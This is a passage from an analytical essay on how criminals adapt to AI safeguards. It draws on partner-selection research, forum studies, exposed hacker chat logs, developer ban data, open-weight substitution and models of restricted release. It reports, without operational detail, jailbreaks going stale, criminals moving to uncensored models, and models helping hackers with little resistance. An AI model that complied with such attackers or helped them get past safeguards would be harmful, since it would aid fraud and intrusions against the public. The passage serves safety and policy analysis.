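The same logic implies that safe people can protect others by remaining available as partners. *Economic considerations for social distancing and behavioral based policies during an epidemic* (Fenichel, 2013) presents a model in which people who have recovered and become immune "soak up" contacts that infectious people would otherwise have had with someone vulnerable. A rule that makes everyone reduce contacts equally keeps immune people at home too, and can leave society worse off than no rule.

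### Serosorting

The people in Kremer's model know how common HIV is but not who has it. Serosorting, or choosing partners of the same HIV status, depends on information about individuals, which can make a large difference to an epidemic. Jolad, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Epidemic Spreading on Preferred Degree Adaptive Networks*, simulated people who drop contacts as a disease spreads. Dropping contacts regardless of who was ill reduced the number of people infected, but didn't change how infectious the disease had to be to keep spreading. Avoiding people who were ill changed that threshold as well.

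Studies of actual serosorting find that it protects against HIV less than condoms do, but more than having no strategy. *Serosorting and HIV/STI Infection among HIV-Negative MSM and Transgender People* combined three studies of men who have sex with men. The odds of catching HIV were 1.8 times as high for men who serosorted as for men who always used condoms, but less than half as high as for men who did neither. *Seroadaptive Practices* (Vallabhaneni, Li and colleagues, 2012) followed 12,277 men in North America, of whom 663 caught HIV. Men who serosorted had twice the risk of men who had no unprotected anal sex, and 38% less risk than men who had unprotected sex with no strategy. None of these studies could assign men to serosort at random, so the men who chose to do it may have differed from the others in other ways.

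The extra risk probably arises because people are often wrong about who has HIV. Suppose 16 of every 100 available partners have it, as in the example above, and a fifth of those 16 do not know. If everyone is honest, 87.2 people will say they do not have HIV, and 3.2 of them will be wrong. Someone who chooses only from this group faces a 3.7% chance that a partner has HIV, instead of 16%. Using a condom that prevents 80% of infections, without choosing partners by status, would be slightly better, equivalent to cutting the 16% to 3.2%. If half the people with HIV did not know they had it, choosing by status would only reduce the chance to 8.7%, and condoms would be far better.

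In *HIV serostatus knowledge and serostatus disclosure*, Marcus, Schink and colleagues (2017) surveyed and tested men in 13 European cities and identified 111 who might have exposed their latest partner to HIV. In 20 of these cases, the man had unknowingly given his partner the wrong status. Other men lie, and some guess. Several of those interviewed for *Conceptualizing safer sex in a new era* knew that judging partners by impression did not work, but did it anyway because it was comforting.

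People's choice of partners can also change how well another safeguard works. In *Beyond Risk Compensation*, Delva and Helleringer (2016) modelled HIV treatment, which makes patients far less infectious. They held the number of partners and condom use fixed, so nobody in the model took more risks. Treatment did not reduce new infections in the model if people with a diagnosis paired only with each other.

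Suppose 10 people in 100 have HIV, five of them have been diagnosed, and treatment makes those five completely non-infectious. For someone without HIV who chooses partners at random, treatment cuts the share of infectious partners from 10% to 5%. Complete sorting, in which diagnosed people partner only with each other, cuts it to 5.3% without treatment, because five of the other 95 people have undiagnosed HIV. Adding treatment to sorting leaves the share at 5.3%, since the diagnosed people already had no partners they could infect. A forecaster who estimated the two effects separately and combined them would overestimate the total reduction.

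Something similar could happen with AI monitoring, though this is an analogy. If everyone planning serious harm already avoids monitored models, better monitoring will not stop any of them.

### The difference from adverse selection

In adverse selection, one side of a market cannot tell good options from bad, and the good ones leave. In George Akerlof's standard example, buyers who cannot recognise a sound used car will pay only an average price, so owners of sound cars keep them and the average car for sale gets worse. Heinsalu describes Kremer's pool in terms of adverse selection, and Kremer's earlier paper cites Akerlof.

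Serosorting, or choosing partners by their HIV status, depends on knowing that status, whereas adverse selection arises when people lack such information. A cheap and reliable HIV test would reassure cautious people and keep them in the pool of potential partners, but it would also make it easier to avoid anyone who tested positive. AI developers sort their users in a similar way when they check identities or give chosen defenders early access to a model.

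The two can occur together. Suppose an online forum has 80 reliable criminals and 20 cheats and informers, so a random partner is bad 20% of the time. Half of the reliable criminals know each other and move to a private group. A random partner on the forum is now bad 33% of the time, which gives the remaining reliable members a reason to leave too.

Cheats and informers in a pool of criminals help the public by endangering the criminals, whereas HIV in a pool of sexual partners harms the public. The private group doesn't offer the public the same benefit, because its members can now work together with less fear of betrayal.

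### How criminals find partners, and why trust limits them

In *A systematic review and Bayesian meta-analysis of co-offending characteristics*, Klymentiev, Harvey and colleagues combined 110 studies from 17 countries and found that about 29% of offences involved more than one person, while about half of offenders had committed a crime with someone else. Offenders tend to choose people they are already close to, and those who keep working together come to trust each other more. Someone who wants to commit a crime but has no criminal friends may therefore struggle to find help.

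*Spillovers in Criminal Networks* (Lindquist, Patacchini and colleagues, 2024) found that after an offender died, the people who had committed crimes with him offended less. Their other partners also offended less, though the drop was smaller. This is good evidence that losing a partner reduces crime, because the death usually has little to do with the survivors' own plans. Part of the effect may come from losing what the dead man knew, such as how likely the police were to catch them.

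A partner can also inform on the others. After the FBI arrested Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking group LulzSec, in 2011, he helped the bureau build cases against other members. One case cannot show how common this is, but the risk grows quickly with the size of the group. If each partner independently has a 5% chance of giving the plan away, a plan with two partners has about a 90% chance of staying secret, and a plan with ten has about a 60% chance.

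Criminals can easily meet possible partners online, but it is hard to know who they are. A book review published by the London School of Economics describes the danger that an anonymous contact is a fraudster, an extortionist or an undercover officer. Criminals cannot sue a partner who cheats them, and online they may not even know whom to threaten. Lusthaus (2012), in *Trust in the world of cybercrime*, notes that cybercriminals collaborate widely, even though one might expect these risks to make them work alone. To study how they manage this, Lusthaus (2025) used forum archives, court documents and interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals.

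Criminals have copied the methods of legitimate online shops to choose whom to work with. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes criminal marketplaces with ratings, written reviews, and escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. These features let someone deal with thousands of strangers instead of a handful of friends. *Reputation influences collaboration within cryptomarket for drugs* (Ruiter, 2019) describes research on how buyers and sellers of illegal drugs use reputation in the same way.

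Such markets let a criminal buy a service, such as access to a company's network, instead of finding a partner. The seller doesn't need to know what the buyer is planning, so he has less to tell the police. The buyer has to trust the seller only until the sale is complete.

The option of hiring skilled help affects the baseline for estimates of AI uplift. If a novice can already hire a hacker for a few hundred dollars, an AI model with the same skills adds less than a comparison with an unaided novice suggests. It adds more where no such market exists, as is probably the case for making pathogens.

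### Whether AI replaces an accomplice or makes one more valuable

Research on criminal partnerships is about people, so applying it to AI means guessing how offenders will treat software that can do part of a partner's work. An AI model could replace a skilled accomplice, which would remove both a barrier to the crime and a person who might inform on the offender. Or it could help skilled people most, which would give novices more reason to seek them as partners.

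The first case is replacement, illustrated here with invented numbers. Of 100 novices who want a skilled accomplice, ten find one. An accomplice gives a novice a 20% chance of success, but three accomplices in ten give the plan away before it is finished, which reduces the chance to 14%. The other 90 novices have no chance alone, so the expected number of successes is 1.4.

Now suppose an open-weight model gives anyone a 5% chance of success. The ten novices with accomplices keep them, and the other 90 use the model. Expected successes rise to 5.9. The model is much less useful than an accomplice, but it has a large effect because everybody can get it.

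If the model improves until it gives a 15% chance, the ten will drop their accomplices too. Expected successes then reach 15, and the police lose the three accomplices who would have given a plan away. In general, a novice who cares only about success will prefer the AI model when:

p(AI) × (1 − m) > p(accomplice) × (1 − b)

Here each p is the chance of success if nobody gives the plan away, b is the chance that the accomplice gives it away, and m is the chance that the AI developer's monitoring exposes it. For an open-weight model on the novice's own computer, m is zero. If a developer's monitoring catches 40% of such plans, p for its model has to be above 23% to beat the accomplice. Monitoring therefore brings back some of the risk of exposure that a criminal would avoid by using software instead of an accomplice. The formula treats exposure as no worse than any other failure, so someone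 who fears prison more than failure would give more weight to both b and m.

Suppose instead that AI doubles the chance of success with an accomplice, from 20% to 40%, and does nothing for novices on their own. After allowing for betrayal, a novice with an accomplice now has a 28% chance. More novices will look for accomplices, and skilled people who work faster can help more of them. If 20 novices find accomplices instead of 10, expected successes rise to 5.6.

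That is close to the 5.9 in the first case, but six accomplices now give a plan away instead of three, so the police gain more from infiltrating criminal groups and offering deals to informers. If AI replaces accomplices, the police gain less from these tactics, and a government would do better to watch purchases of equipment or protect likely targets.

Whether AI leads people to drop their partners or to look for better ones probably depends on the crime. Mythos Preview's success in the simulated network attack suggests that AI can already do much of a skilled hacker's work. But an accomplice may also supply money, a laboratory or a bank account for the proceeds, which a chatbot's advice does not replace. Trials in which every participant must work alone cannot show which effect AI has.

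### What bans leave behind

Enforcement also changes the mix of people who remain. If a developer's bans mostly catch careless users, those left will be more capable on average, even if nobody has learned anything. In this invented example, 100 people misuse a model:

| | Careless users | Careful users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number before bans | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Chance of success each | 1% | 10% | 2.8% on average |
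| Share banned | 75% | 10% | 62% |
| Number after bans | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Expected successes before | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Expected successes after | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The developer has removed 62% of the people misusing its model but only 29% of the expected harm. The average chance of success among those who remain has risen from 2.8% to 5.3%. A static model that multiplied the 38 remaining users by the old average would predict 1.1 successes, about half the true number.

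The bans still help, because removing people cannot increase harm unless those who remain change their behaviour. With the careless users gone, the careful ones might identify good partners more easily. This would cancel the benefit of the bans if it raised their chance of success from 10% to 14.4%. They might also learn from other people's bans, and discussions on criminal forums can help them do this.

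The arithmetic is certain, but the assumption that bans mostly catch careless people may be wrong. For example, skilled users might send far more requests than novices, giving the monitoring system more chances to detect them. If bans caught both groups at the same rate, the average would not change, and the number of accounts removed would be a fair measure of the harm prevented.

Evidence on imprisonment also suggests that removing one offender can reduce crime among his associates. *Incarceration Spillovers in Criminal and Family Networks* (Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues) compared defendants whose cases were assigned to different judges more or less at random. When a court sent a defendant to prison, the chance that his criminal associates would face charges over the next four years fell by 51 percentage points. Crime fell more among associates than it did for the defendant himself, so an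 evaluation that counted only the defendant's crimes would have missed most of the benefit.

An account ban is much milder than prison, though. The banned user can still advise his friends and may return the next day with a new account. His associates lose little and may not hear about the ban, so there is no good reason to expect an effect as large as the one Bhuller and colleagues found.

A developer cannot measure the selection effect from its bans alone, because it sees only the people it catches. To measure it, the developer could have testers of different abilities open accounts and attempt the same forbidden tasks without telling the monitoring team. If monitoring caught 75% of the novices and 10% of the experts, the developer would know that its count of banned accounts greatly overstated the harm it had prevented.

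## What criminals have done when AI models refused or banned them

A developer that bans someone usually cannot see what that person does next, so researchers have studied criminal forums, chat logs that hackers left exposed online, and the attacks themselves. Their findings from 2025 and 2026 conflict. One team found that safeguards held novices back, another found that they had little effect, and a security company reported that safeguards were driving criminals to open-weight models.

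### What criminals tell each other

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels about hacking, fraud and easy money. Using search terms such as "GPT" and "Claude", they found 97,895 threads that began between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and December 2025. They sorted these by topic with software and read about 3,200 of them closely. For an update, they expanded the collection to 175,290 threads by July 2026 and read 575 threads.

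Until late 2024, sellers on these forums advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, which Hughes and colleagues call "Dark AI". Forum members asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had succeeded with them. One much-publicised chatbot soon left the market. In 2024, people who appeared to be its developers said it was only an unrestricted chatbot, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do as well or better.

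Interest moved to jailbreaking the mainstream models. This worked at first, but from late 2024 forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. But these models were slower and much weaker, and they needed a lot of computing power. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to hinder large-scale criminal use of AI by novices. They call this finding counter-intuitive, and their paper is generally critical of the AI industry, so they had no obvious reason to favor it.

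Many other forum members never asked for anything a model would refuse. They wanted help with ordinary programming, often for a hobby or a legitimate job. In early 2026 large numbers of them started using Claude, but still mainly for code that any business needs, legal or not. Those who could already program saved time. Novices found the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums more useful than AI, so they may lose little by going back to them when a model refuses.

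Fake sexual images of real people are a clearer case of safeguards keeping casual users out. In 2023 one forum member offered to make them for $1 each, a business that depended on customers who could not easily make their own. In early 2026 the image generator in Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began allowing such images. People used it to make sexualised and violent pictures of real people, and others called for a ban on the platform. Grok also had a huge audience on X, so ease of use was not the only difference between the two cases. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of these services over time to measure how well safeguards work.

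The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out invitation-only groups, large gangs and state hackers. People with a profitable method may also keep it to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed hacking, someone would be selling the tools or teaching others to use them, as happened with earlier techniques. That is a good argument about tools that can be sold many times, but it is weaker for a method that stops working once other people know about it.

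The security company ReliaQuest also read criminal forums, and it puts more emphasis on people moving to other models. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* reports that criminals still want leading models for difficult work but increasingly prefer open-weight models that will not refuse them. These models are less capable, but they are predictable and can run privately, and no company can end the session. ReliaQuest's June press release (2026) quotes a forum member who found GPT models "unusable for a long time now".

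ReliaQuest sells AI-based defences against cyberattacks, which the press release advertises, so it benefits if customers worry about criminals using AI. It has less to gain from reporting that other companies' safeguards frustrate criminals, which makes that part of its account more credible. But its evidence is a selection of posts. Hughes and colleagues tried using a language model to pick out threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking, and found that these alone would have given a wholly misleading picture of the forums. Likewise, a company that searches for posts about unrestricted models will mostly find people who like them.

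There is evidence that criminals have not abandoned mainstream models. Transmit Security, another vendor, cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike in which criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Some of those mentions may be complaints, though, so the count is a poor measure of use. An earlier study by Cisco Talos, the research group of the technology company Cisco, found that many criminals had turned from unrestricted models to abusing legitimate ones, because unrestricted models needed too much computing power and many sellers of criminal chatbots were frauds. Criminals may have switched back later as open-weight models improved and jailbreaks became less reliable.

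ReliaQuest also describes a trade in accounts intended for security professionals. Anthropic and OpenAI let vetted defenders do cybersecurity work with fewer refusals. One seller advertised such accounts at $140 and later at $600, and one forum member claimed to have paid $500. ReliaQuest could not verify these claims, and Hughes and colleagues saw more fake offers of Claude access in 2026. Still, even a fraudulent seller needs customers who think a leading model with fewer refusals is worth hundreds of dollars when open-weight models are free.

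### What hackers typed

Chat logs can reveal things people would not say on a forum. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026), Biasini and five colleagues at Talos studied logs from the computers of hackers who used AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

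The Talos researchers found that safeguards gave little protection. Most of the hackers got the models to comply without any sophisticated technique, and the refusals that did occur had little effect. One hacker switched from a restricted model to an unrestricted one, which did the job. Another was building tools to flood websites with traffic and knock them offline, and the model refused only after he had the tools.

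The case of the hacker who changed models is a direct observation of displacement, which is rare in this field. But one case cannot show how many others switched models, gave up, or found another way to get the original model to help.

The logs probably make safeguards look weaker than they are. Researchers recognise hackers' logs by the harmful work in them, so they are more likely to notice the logs of people who got a lot of help. Suppose 100 people ask a model to help with an attack. Fifty leave at the first refusal, and 45 of the other 50 get what they want. A researcher who finds only the logs of those who persisted will report that 90% of hackers got past the safeguards, although the true figure is 45%. The sample also leaves out hackers who were careful with their files and people who had already moved to a model that doesn't keep such logs.

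Biasini and the other Talos researchers agree with the Cambridge team about skill. Novices in the logs could build working malware, but it did little and they could not improve it. Skilled hackers built sophisticated tools. If safeguards mainly stop novices, they prevent less harm than the number of people stopped would suggest.

### What AI companies can see

AI companies can read people's requests, including those from people who never boast on a forum or expose their files. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) at Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed, and how much harm followed or could have followed. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher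 rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

In the second half of the period, more users wanted help with tasks attackers carry out after breaking into a network, such as finding accounts and copying data. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

But the share could also have risen because low-risk users left. Suppose Anthropic catches 100 people in the first six months, 33 of them at medium risk or higher. If 41 of the 67 low-risk people then move to open-weight models and nothing else changes, the share rises to 33 out of 59, or 56%. Guru and colleagues write that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, which counts against this explanation. However, they selected the 832 accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because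 these had enough detail to classify, so the sample cannot show whether overall low-risk misuse of Claude grew or shrank.

Use of Claude for phishing fell by 8.6% between the two halves. Phishers may have lost interest in AI, moved to another model that writes emails just as well, or started disguising their requests as ordinary marketing. Anthropic's records could look the same in all three cases.

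Ban counts don't show how many people misuse a model or what they do after being banned. Hughes and colleagues found people actively trading chatbot accounts and asking for help getting around bans. Suppose a developer bans 100 people, and 50 of them return with new accounts and are banned again. If the developer treats each account as a different person, it will count 150 people instead of 100, and it still won't know what happened to the 50 who never came back.

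The companies also disagree with the forum researchers about skill. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between a user's technical sophistication and the rest of the user's risk score. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a later Anthropic report whose cases include a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and a pro-Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

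Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Guru and colleagues point out that the risk score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A novice can score highly because Claude did a lot of dangerous work for him, even if the attack would have failed. The cases in the later report show that small groups can now run serious operations, but a company naturally reports its most striking cases, and these cases are weak evidence about the average forum member.

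Google's threat reports draw on misuse of its Gemini models, on other AI tools, and on break-ins that its Mandiant division investigates for customers. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first malware it had found that calls a language model while running. In February, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By May, the group was describing attackers' use of AI as industrial in scale.

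The reports from later in the year make stronger claims. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, summarises the September report as finding that criminals and state-backed hackers increasingly use AI to automate and expand their attacks. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were increasingly using several AI agents together, with little human direction. Safeguards did not stop attackers in general from using AI, but these reports cannot show how much faster its use would have grown without safeguards, because there was no comparable group of attackers who faced none.

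Google's investigations also show that criminals who buy specialised hacking tools may seem to have left mainstream models while still using them through an intermediary. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a toolkit that a seller on the dark web advertised as custom-made AI for hackers, but it ran on open-source tools and public models, including Gemini. Criminals were stealing other customers' access keys to make such activity possible. Google could disrupt all of the toolkit's buyers at once by blocking the stolen keys, which it couldn't do if they had downloaded a model.

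### How the findings fit together

Safeguards can stop some people, move others elsewhere and make no difference to the rest, and each kind of evidence overrepresents a different group. In this invented example, 100 criminals use a model that has safeguards:

| What they do | Number | On forums | In exposed chat logs | In the developer's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only for ordinary help | 60 | Seldom mention safeguards | Look harmless | Look like other customers |
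| Make harmful requests and get help | 10 | May keep quiet | Easy to recognise | Visible if caught |
| Move to an open-weight model after a refusal | 10 | Recommend it to others | Mostly absent | Disappear |
| Give up after a refusal | 20 | Complain, then fall silent | Leave little trace | Disappear |

The safeguards stopped half of the 40 people who made harmful requests, which is a fifth of the whole group, but each source of evidence gives a different impression. The forums show frustrated users and advice about open-weight models, while the chat logs mostly show harmful requests that succeeded. The developer will see 30 people disappear and may count them all as attacks prevented, although ten of them moved elsewhere.

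The evidence suggests that safeguards deterred or delayed some novices and casual users, while skilled and determined people found another way. Safeguards did nothing to stop criminals who needed only ordinary help. Nobody has measured the size of each group, and the sizes probably differ between fraud, hacking and fake images.

Chat logs could provide better evidence, because one computer may hold records from several AI tools. Researchers could collect every refusal and count how often the same person next tried again, switched to another model or gave up on the task. The logs would still come from careless hackers, but a count would be more informative than the single case of switching that Talos described. The count would need to include unrestricted models, since a hacker who appears to have given up may have continued with a tool the researchers did not check.

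### What people lose by moving to an open-weight model

Switching to a model without safeguards is easier than it used to be. Removing the safety features from an open-weight model once took time and expertise, but it has recently become much more accessible and popular, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The security company ThreatDown counted 6,644 models with labels such as "uncensored" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found criminals sharing scripts for building cheap alternatives to the malicious chatbots that others sell.

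These findings show that substitutes are available, but they don't show that criminals use them widely. People also download unrestricted models for fiction, research and private conversation. In *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, Vicens describes a study with the same limitation. Researchers found thousands of servers running open-source models outside the major platforms' controls, including hundreds of cases in which someone had removed the safety features. They warned that criminals could exploit these servers for spam and phishing, but the warning is not evidence that criminals have done so.

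A criminal who switches to an open-weight model gives up some capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the best open-weight models trail the leading ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, notes that removing a model's refusals can also make it perform worse in general.

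How much a lag of six or seven months matters depends on the task. Suppose half of the people whom a leading model refuses move to an open-weight model, and the rest give up. The offset is then the half who move, multiplied by how well the substitute works compared with the original. With invented chances of success:

| Task | Leading model | Open-weight model | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a convincing scam message | 90% | 90% | 50% |
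| Adapt an existing malicious program | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Carry out a complex attack unaided | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Refusing to write scam messages achieves the least, because older models already write well. Refusals achieve the most against complex attacks, but only until open-weight models catch up with today's leading model. The offset for complex attacks will then also be 50%, and it may be higher because more people will switch models when the substitute works.

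ReliaQuest also argues, without numbers, that safeguards are worthwhile even if they only push criminals onto weaker models. However, someone who switches to a model on his own computer also escapes the developer's monitoring. Suppose he would have a 10% chance of success with a leading model, but the developer would detect and stop 40% of such attempts, which lowers his chance to 6%. If an early refusal sends him to an unmonitored open-weight model with which he has a 7% chance, the refusal has slightly raised his chance of success. A developer with good monitoring may therefore do better to investigate some users before revealing that it has noticed them, although it then has to be sure of stopping them in time.

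Developers of open-weight models can also make their models less useful to criminals who switch to them. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%.

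The removal roughly doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous version. The new model was still far more capable than the one a hacker would have been using before. Whether the removal prevented much harm depends on which tasks the model lost, which an overall score does not show. The loss of 9.5 points could matter a great deal if those tasks were the hardest steps of an attack, but it might hardly matter if they were alternative ways of doing the same thing.

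Leaving material out of training has an advantage over training a model to refuse. A user who removes the refusals gets access to whatever the model learned in training, but he would still have to find the missing material and train the model on it, or look up what he needs elsewhere. A skilled group could do this more easily than a novice, so this safeguard too probably works best against the people who were least likely to succeed.

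### How scams have changed

Scammers have little trouble finding a model to write for them, because a fraudulent message often looks like an ordinary one. They face more resistance from the websites they use and from increasingly wary victims. Sophos (2026), a security company, reports that AI has made scams cheaper to produce, easier to run on a large scale and more convincing across languages. In one case, a victim in Britain took months of AI-themed lessons that led to a fake investment platform.

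Hughes and colleagues found that forum members used AI mainly for low-level fraud and other schemes that were already heavily automated and earn very little per attempt. In romance scams, where a criminal fakes attraction to get money, they used AI to talk to more people at once, produce more realistic pictures and voices, and create fake profiles.

They also complained that the business was getting harder. Potential victims had become suspicious of automated messages, some now preferred to talk to a romantic chatbot, and paid subscription sites such as OnlyFans were drawing customers away. Some scammers responded by contacting more people, while others put more personal effort into fewer targets. One forum member advised another, who worked with a real woman, to advertise that she was real and to raise his prices. Some people moved from fraud to providing automation for the agencies that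 manage performers' accounts.

A static forecast leaves out these responses on both sides. Suppose a scammer contacts 1,000 people a month and deceives 1% of them, or ten people. AI then lets him contact 10,000 a month. If people stay as trusting as before, he will deceive 100. If people become more suspicious because so many scammers are doing the same thing, and only 0.2% are fooled, he will deceive 20. That is twice as many victims as before, but a forecast based on the number of messages would have predicted ten times as many.

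Competition between criminals can also eliminate their gains from AI. In 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw many forum members announce that they had finished a project with AI and then complain that they couldn't make money from it. Prices for software work were falling, and some people were taking low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income from fraud. This is poor evidence about harm to the public, because victims can lose more in total while each scammer earns less, if there are enough scammers.

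Official loss figures do not yet separate these effects. AI tools for scammers were spreading during the first year of Britain's refund rule, when losses to authorised push payment fraud were about a fifth below their 2023 level. The banks' stronger controls could have hidden an increase caused by AI or by careless customers. The rise in small scams in mid-2025 could have come from cheap automated fraud, or from scammers choosing smaller payments to avoid the banks' attention.

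Asking victims whether a criminal used AI would help only partly, because they often cannot tell. Suppose scams that use AI cost people £100 million one year, and victims recognise the AI in scams that account for half of that, so officials record £50 million. The next year losses rise to £150 million, but the fakes are better and victims recognise only a third. Officials record £50 million again, and the problem appears not to have grown. Investigators could correct for this by examining a random sample of scams each year, if they could obtain the messages, recordings and accounts the scammers used.

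## How defenders adapt, and who is delayed by restricting access

Companies and the public also respond when attackers get better tools. They fix software, check payments twice and grow suspicious of strangers. A threat model that leaves out these responses usually overstates risk.

Suppose a new AI model raises the chance that an attack on a hospital succeeds from 10% to 30%. A forecast that assumes hospitals don't adapt would predict 30 successes from 100 attacks a year. If 80 of those attacks target hospitals that have improved their defences enough to bring the chance back to 10%, the expected number falls to 14 (80 × 10% + 20 × 30%). The forecast of 30 would still be right until the hospitals adapt, and afterwards too if attackers could tell which hospitals had not adapted and attacked only those.

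### Societal adaptation

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. They divide the route to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. An AI developer's own safeguards act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, as in the case of criminals who send personalised scam emails to a company's staff to steal its secrets:

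- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive. The company could hide its employees' names and contact details.
- Defence makes harmful use less likely to succeed. The company could train staff to spot the emails and let fewer people open sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. The company could keep false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer of the stolen files cannot rely on them.

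Bernardi and colleagues expect developers' safeguards to become less effective as more organisations can afford to build powerful models. Safeguards also interfere with good uses. For example, a model that refuses questions about viruses may hinder medical students as well as terrorists.

Adaptation happens partly by itself, but it usually needs planning and money. Bernardi and colleagues point out that British pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because pedestrians became more careful.

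Their definition takes the spread of AI as given, but they also expect adaptation to make it safer to release models openly. As with other safeguards, developers may respond by releasing more models openly, which would offset some of the reduction in harm.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The first model with a dangerous capability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later a similar model may run on a gaming laptop. Toner argues that trying to prevent the capability's spread permanently would require increasing surveillance and become less effective over time. She proposes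 using the delay to prepare, for instance by helping power companies improve their security or by stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

According to Toner, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can lengthen it by recognising the danger sooner. Suppose a capability appears in January and everyone has it a year later. If nobody notices it until April, defenders have nine months to prepare. Better testing that caught it in January would give them three more months, as would delaying wide release by three months.

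The buffer may still be too short. If open-weight models trail the leading ones by six or seven months in cybersecurity, a two-year plan to replace old hospital computers will finish far too late. Toner also warns that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes released models much better at hacking.

### Who finds a substitute first

The buffer ends at different times for different people. A spy agency or rich criminal gang may steal a withheld model, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival model from another country. Volunteers who maintain free software may have none of these options. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically.

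In the model, a developer withholds a powerful AI system. Sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each look for an adequate substitute and find one at a random time. Adversaries find one at a rate of λS per year, and defenders at a rate of λD. The average wait is 1/λ years, and:

Chance of having a substitute after t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for adversaries and 0.70 per year for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At these rates, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after one year.

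To compare access over the whole future, Commey gives less weight to later years, using a discount rate ρ. The weighted share of the future in which a group has a substitute is then:

λ ÷ (λ + ρ)

With ρ at 0.35, the share is 73% for adversaries and 67% for defenders. The group with the higher rate always has the higher share, so restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when λS is larger than λD.

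If the developer releases the system instead, everyone has it immediately. Without release, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack access after a year. Release therefore gives access to a larger share of defenders, though they don't necessarily benefit more. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the system, so release adds slightly more to adversaries' capability than to defenders'.

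Release also gives access to opportunists, who lack the skill or patience to look for a substitute but will misuse a system that anyone can download. Suppose access for all defenders would prevent £100 million of harm a year, and access for all sophisticated adversaries would cause £100 million. At the end of the first year, release prevents an extra £50 million of harm a year and causes an extra £39 million, a net benefit of £11 million a year. If opportunists cause another £20 million a year, the result is a net harm of £9 million a year.

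Commey's full comparison also includes the benefits of ordinary use and the disadvantage that a released model cannot be recalled. It covers four policies: keeping the system restricted, giving chosen defenders a head start before public release, releasing it immediately with safeguards, and releasing it with minimal restrictions. With the illustrative values, a head start of about 21 months ranks first, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards.

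Commey then tried 2,048 other combinations of values, and each policy was best in some of them. Permanent restriction was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38% of those with the most. These percentages depend on the values Commey chose, so they are not probabilities, and the model does not show that release is generally better than restriction.

The model also leaves out some changes in behaviour. Each group chooses how hard to look for a substitute, but neither looks harder when the other is ahead or when the restriction is tighter. If news of a powerful secret AI model made spies try harder to steal it, the restriction itself would raise λS.

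### When a head start helps

A head start helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at a rate of μ per year, and the developer releases the model to everyone after τ years, Commey calculates:

Chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders beat adversaries when they have unlimited time. The second part reduces it to allow for the deadline.

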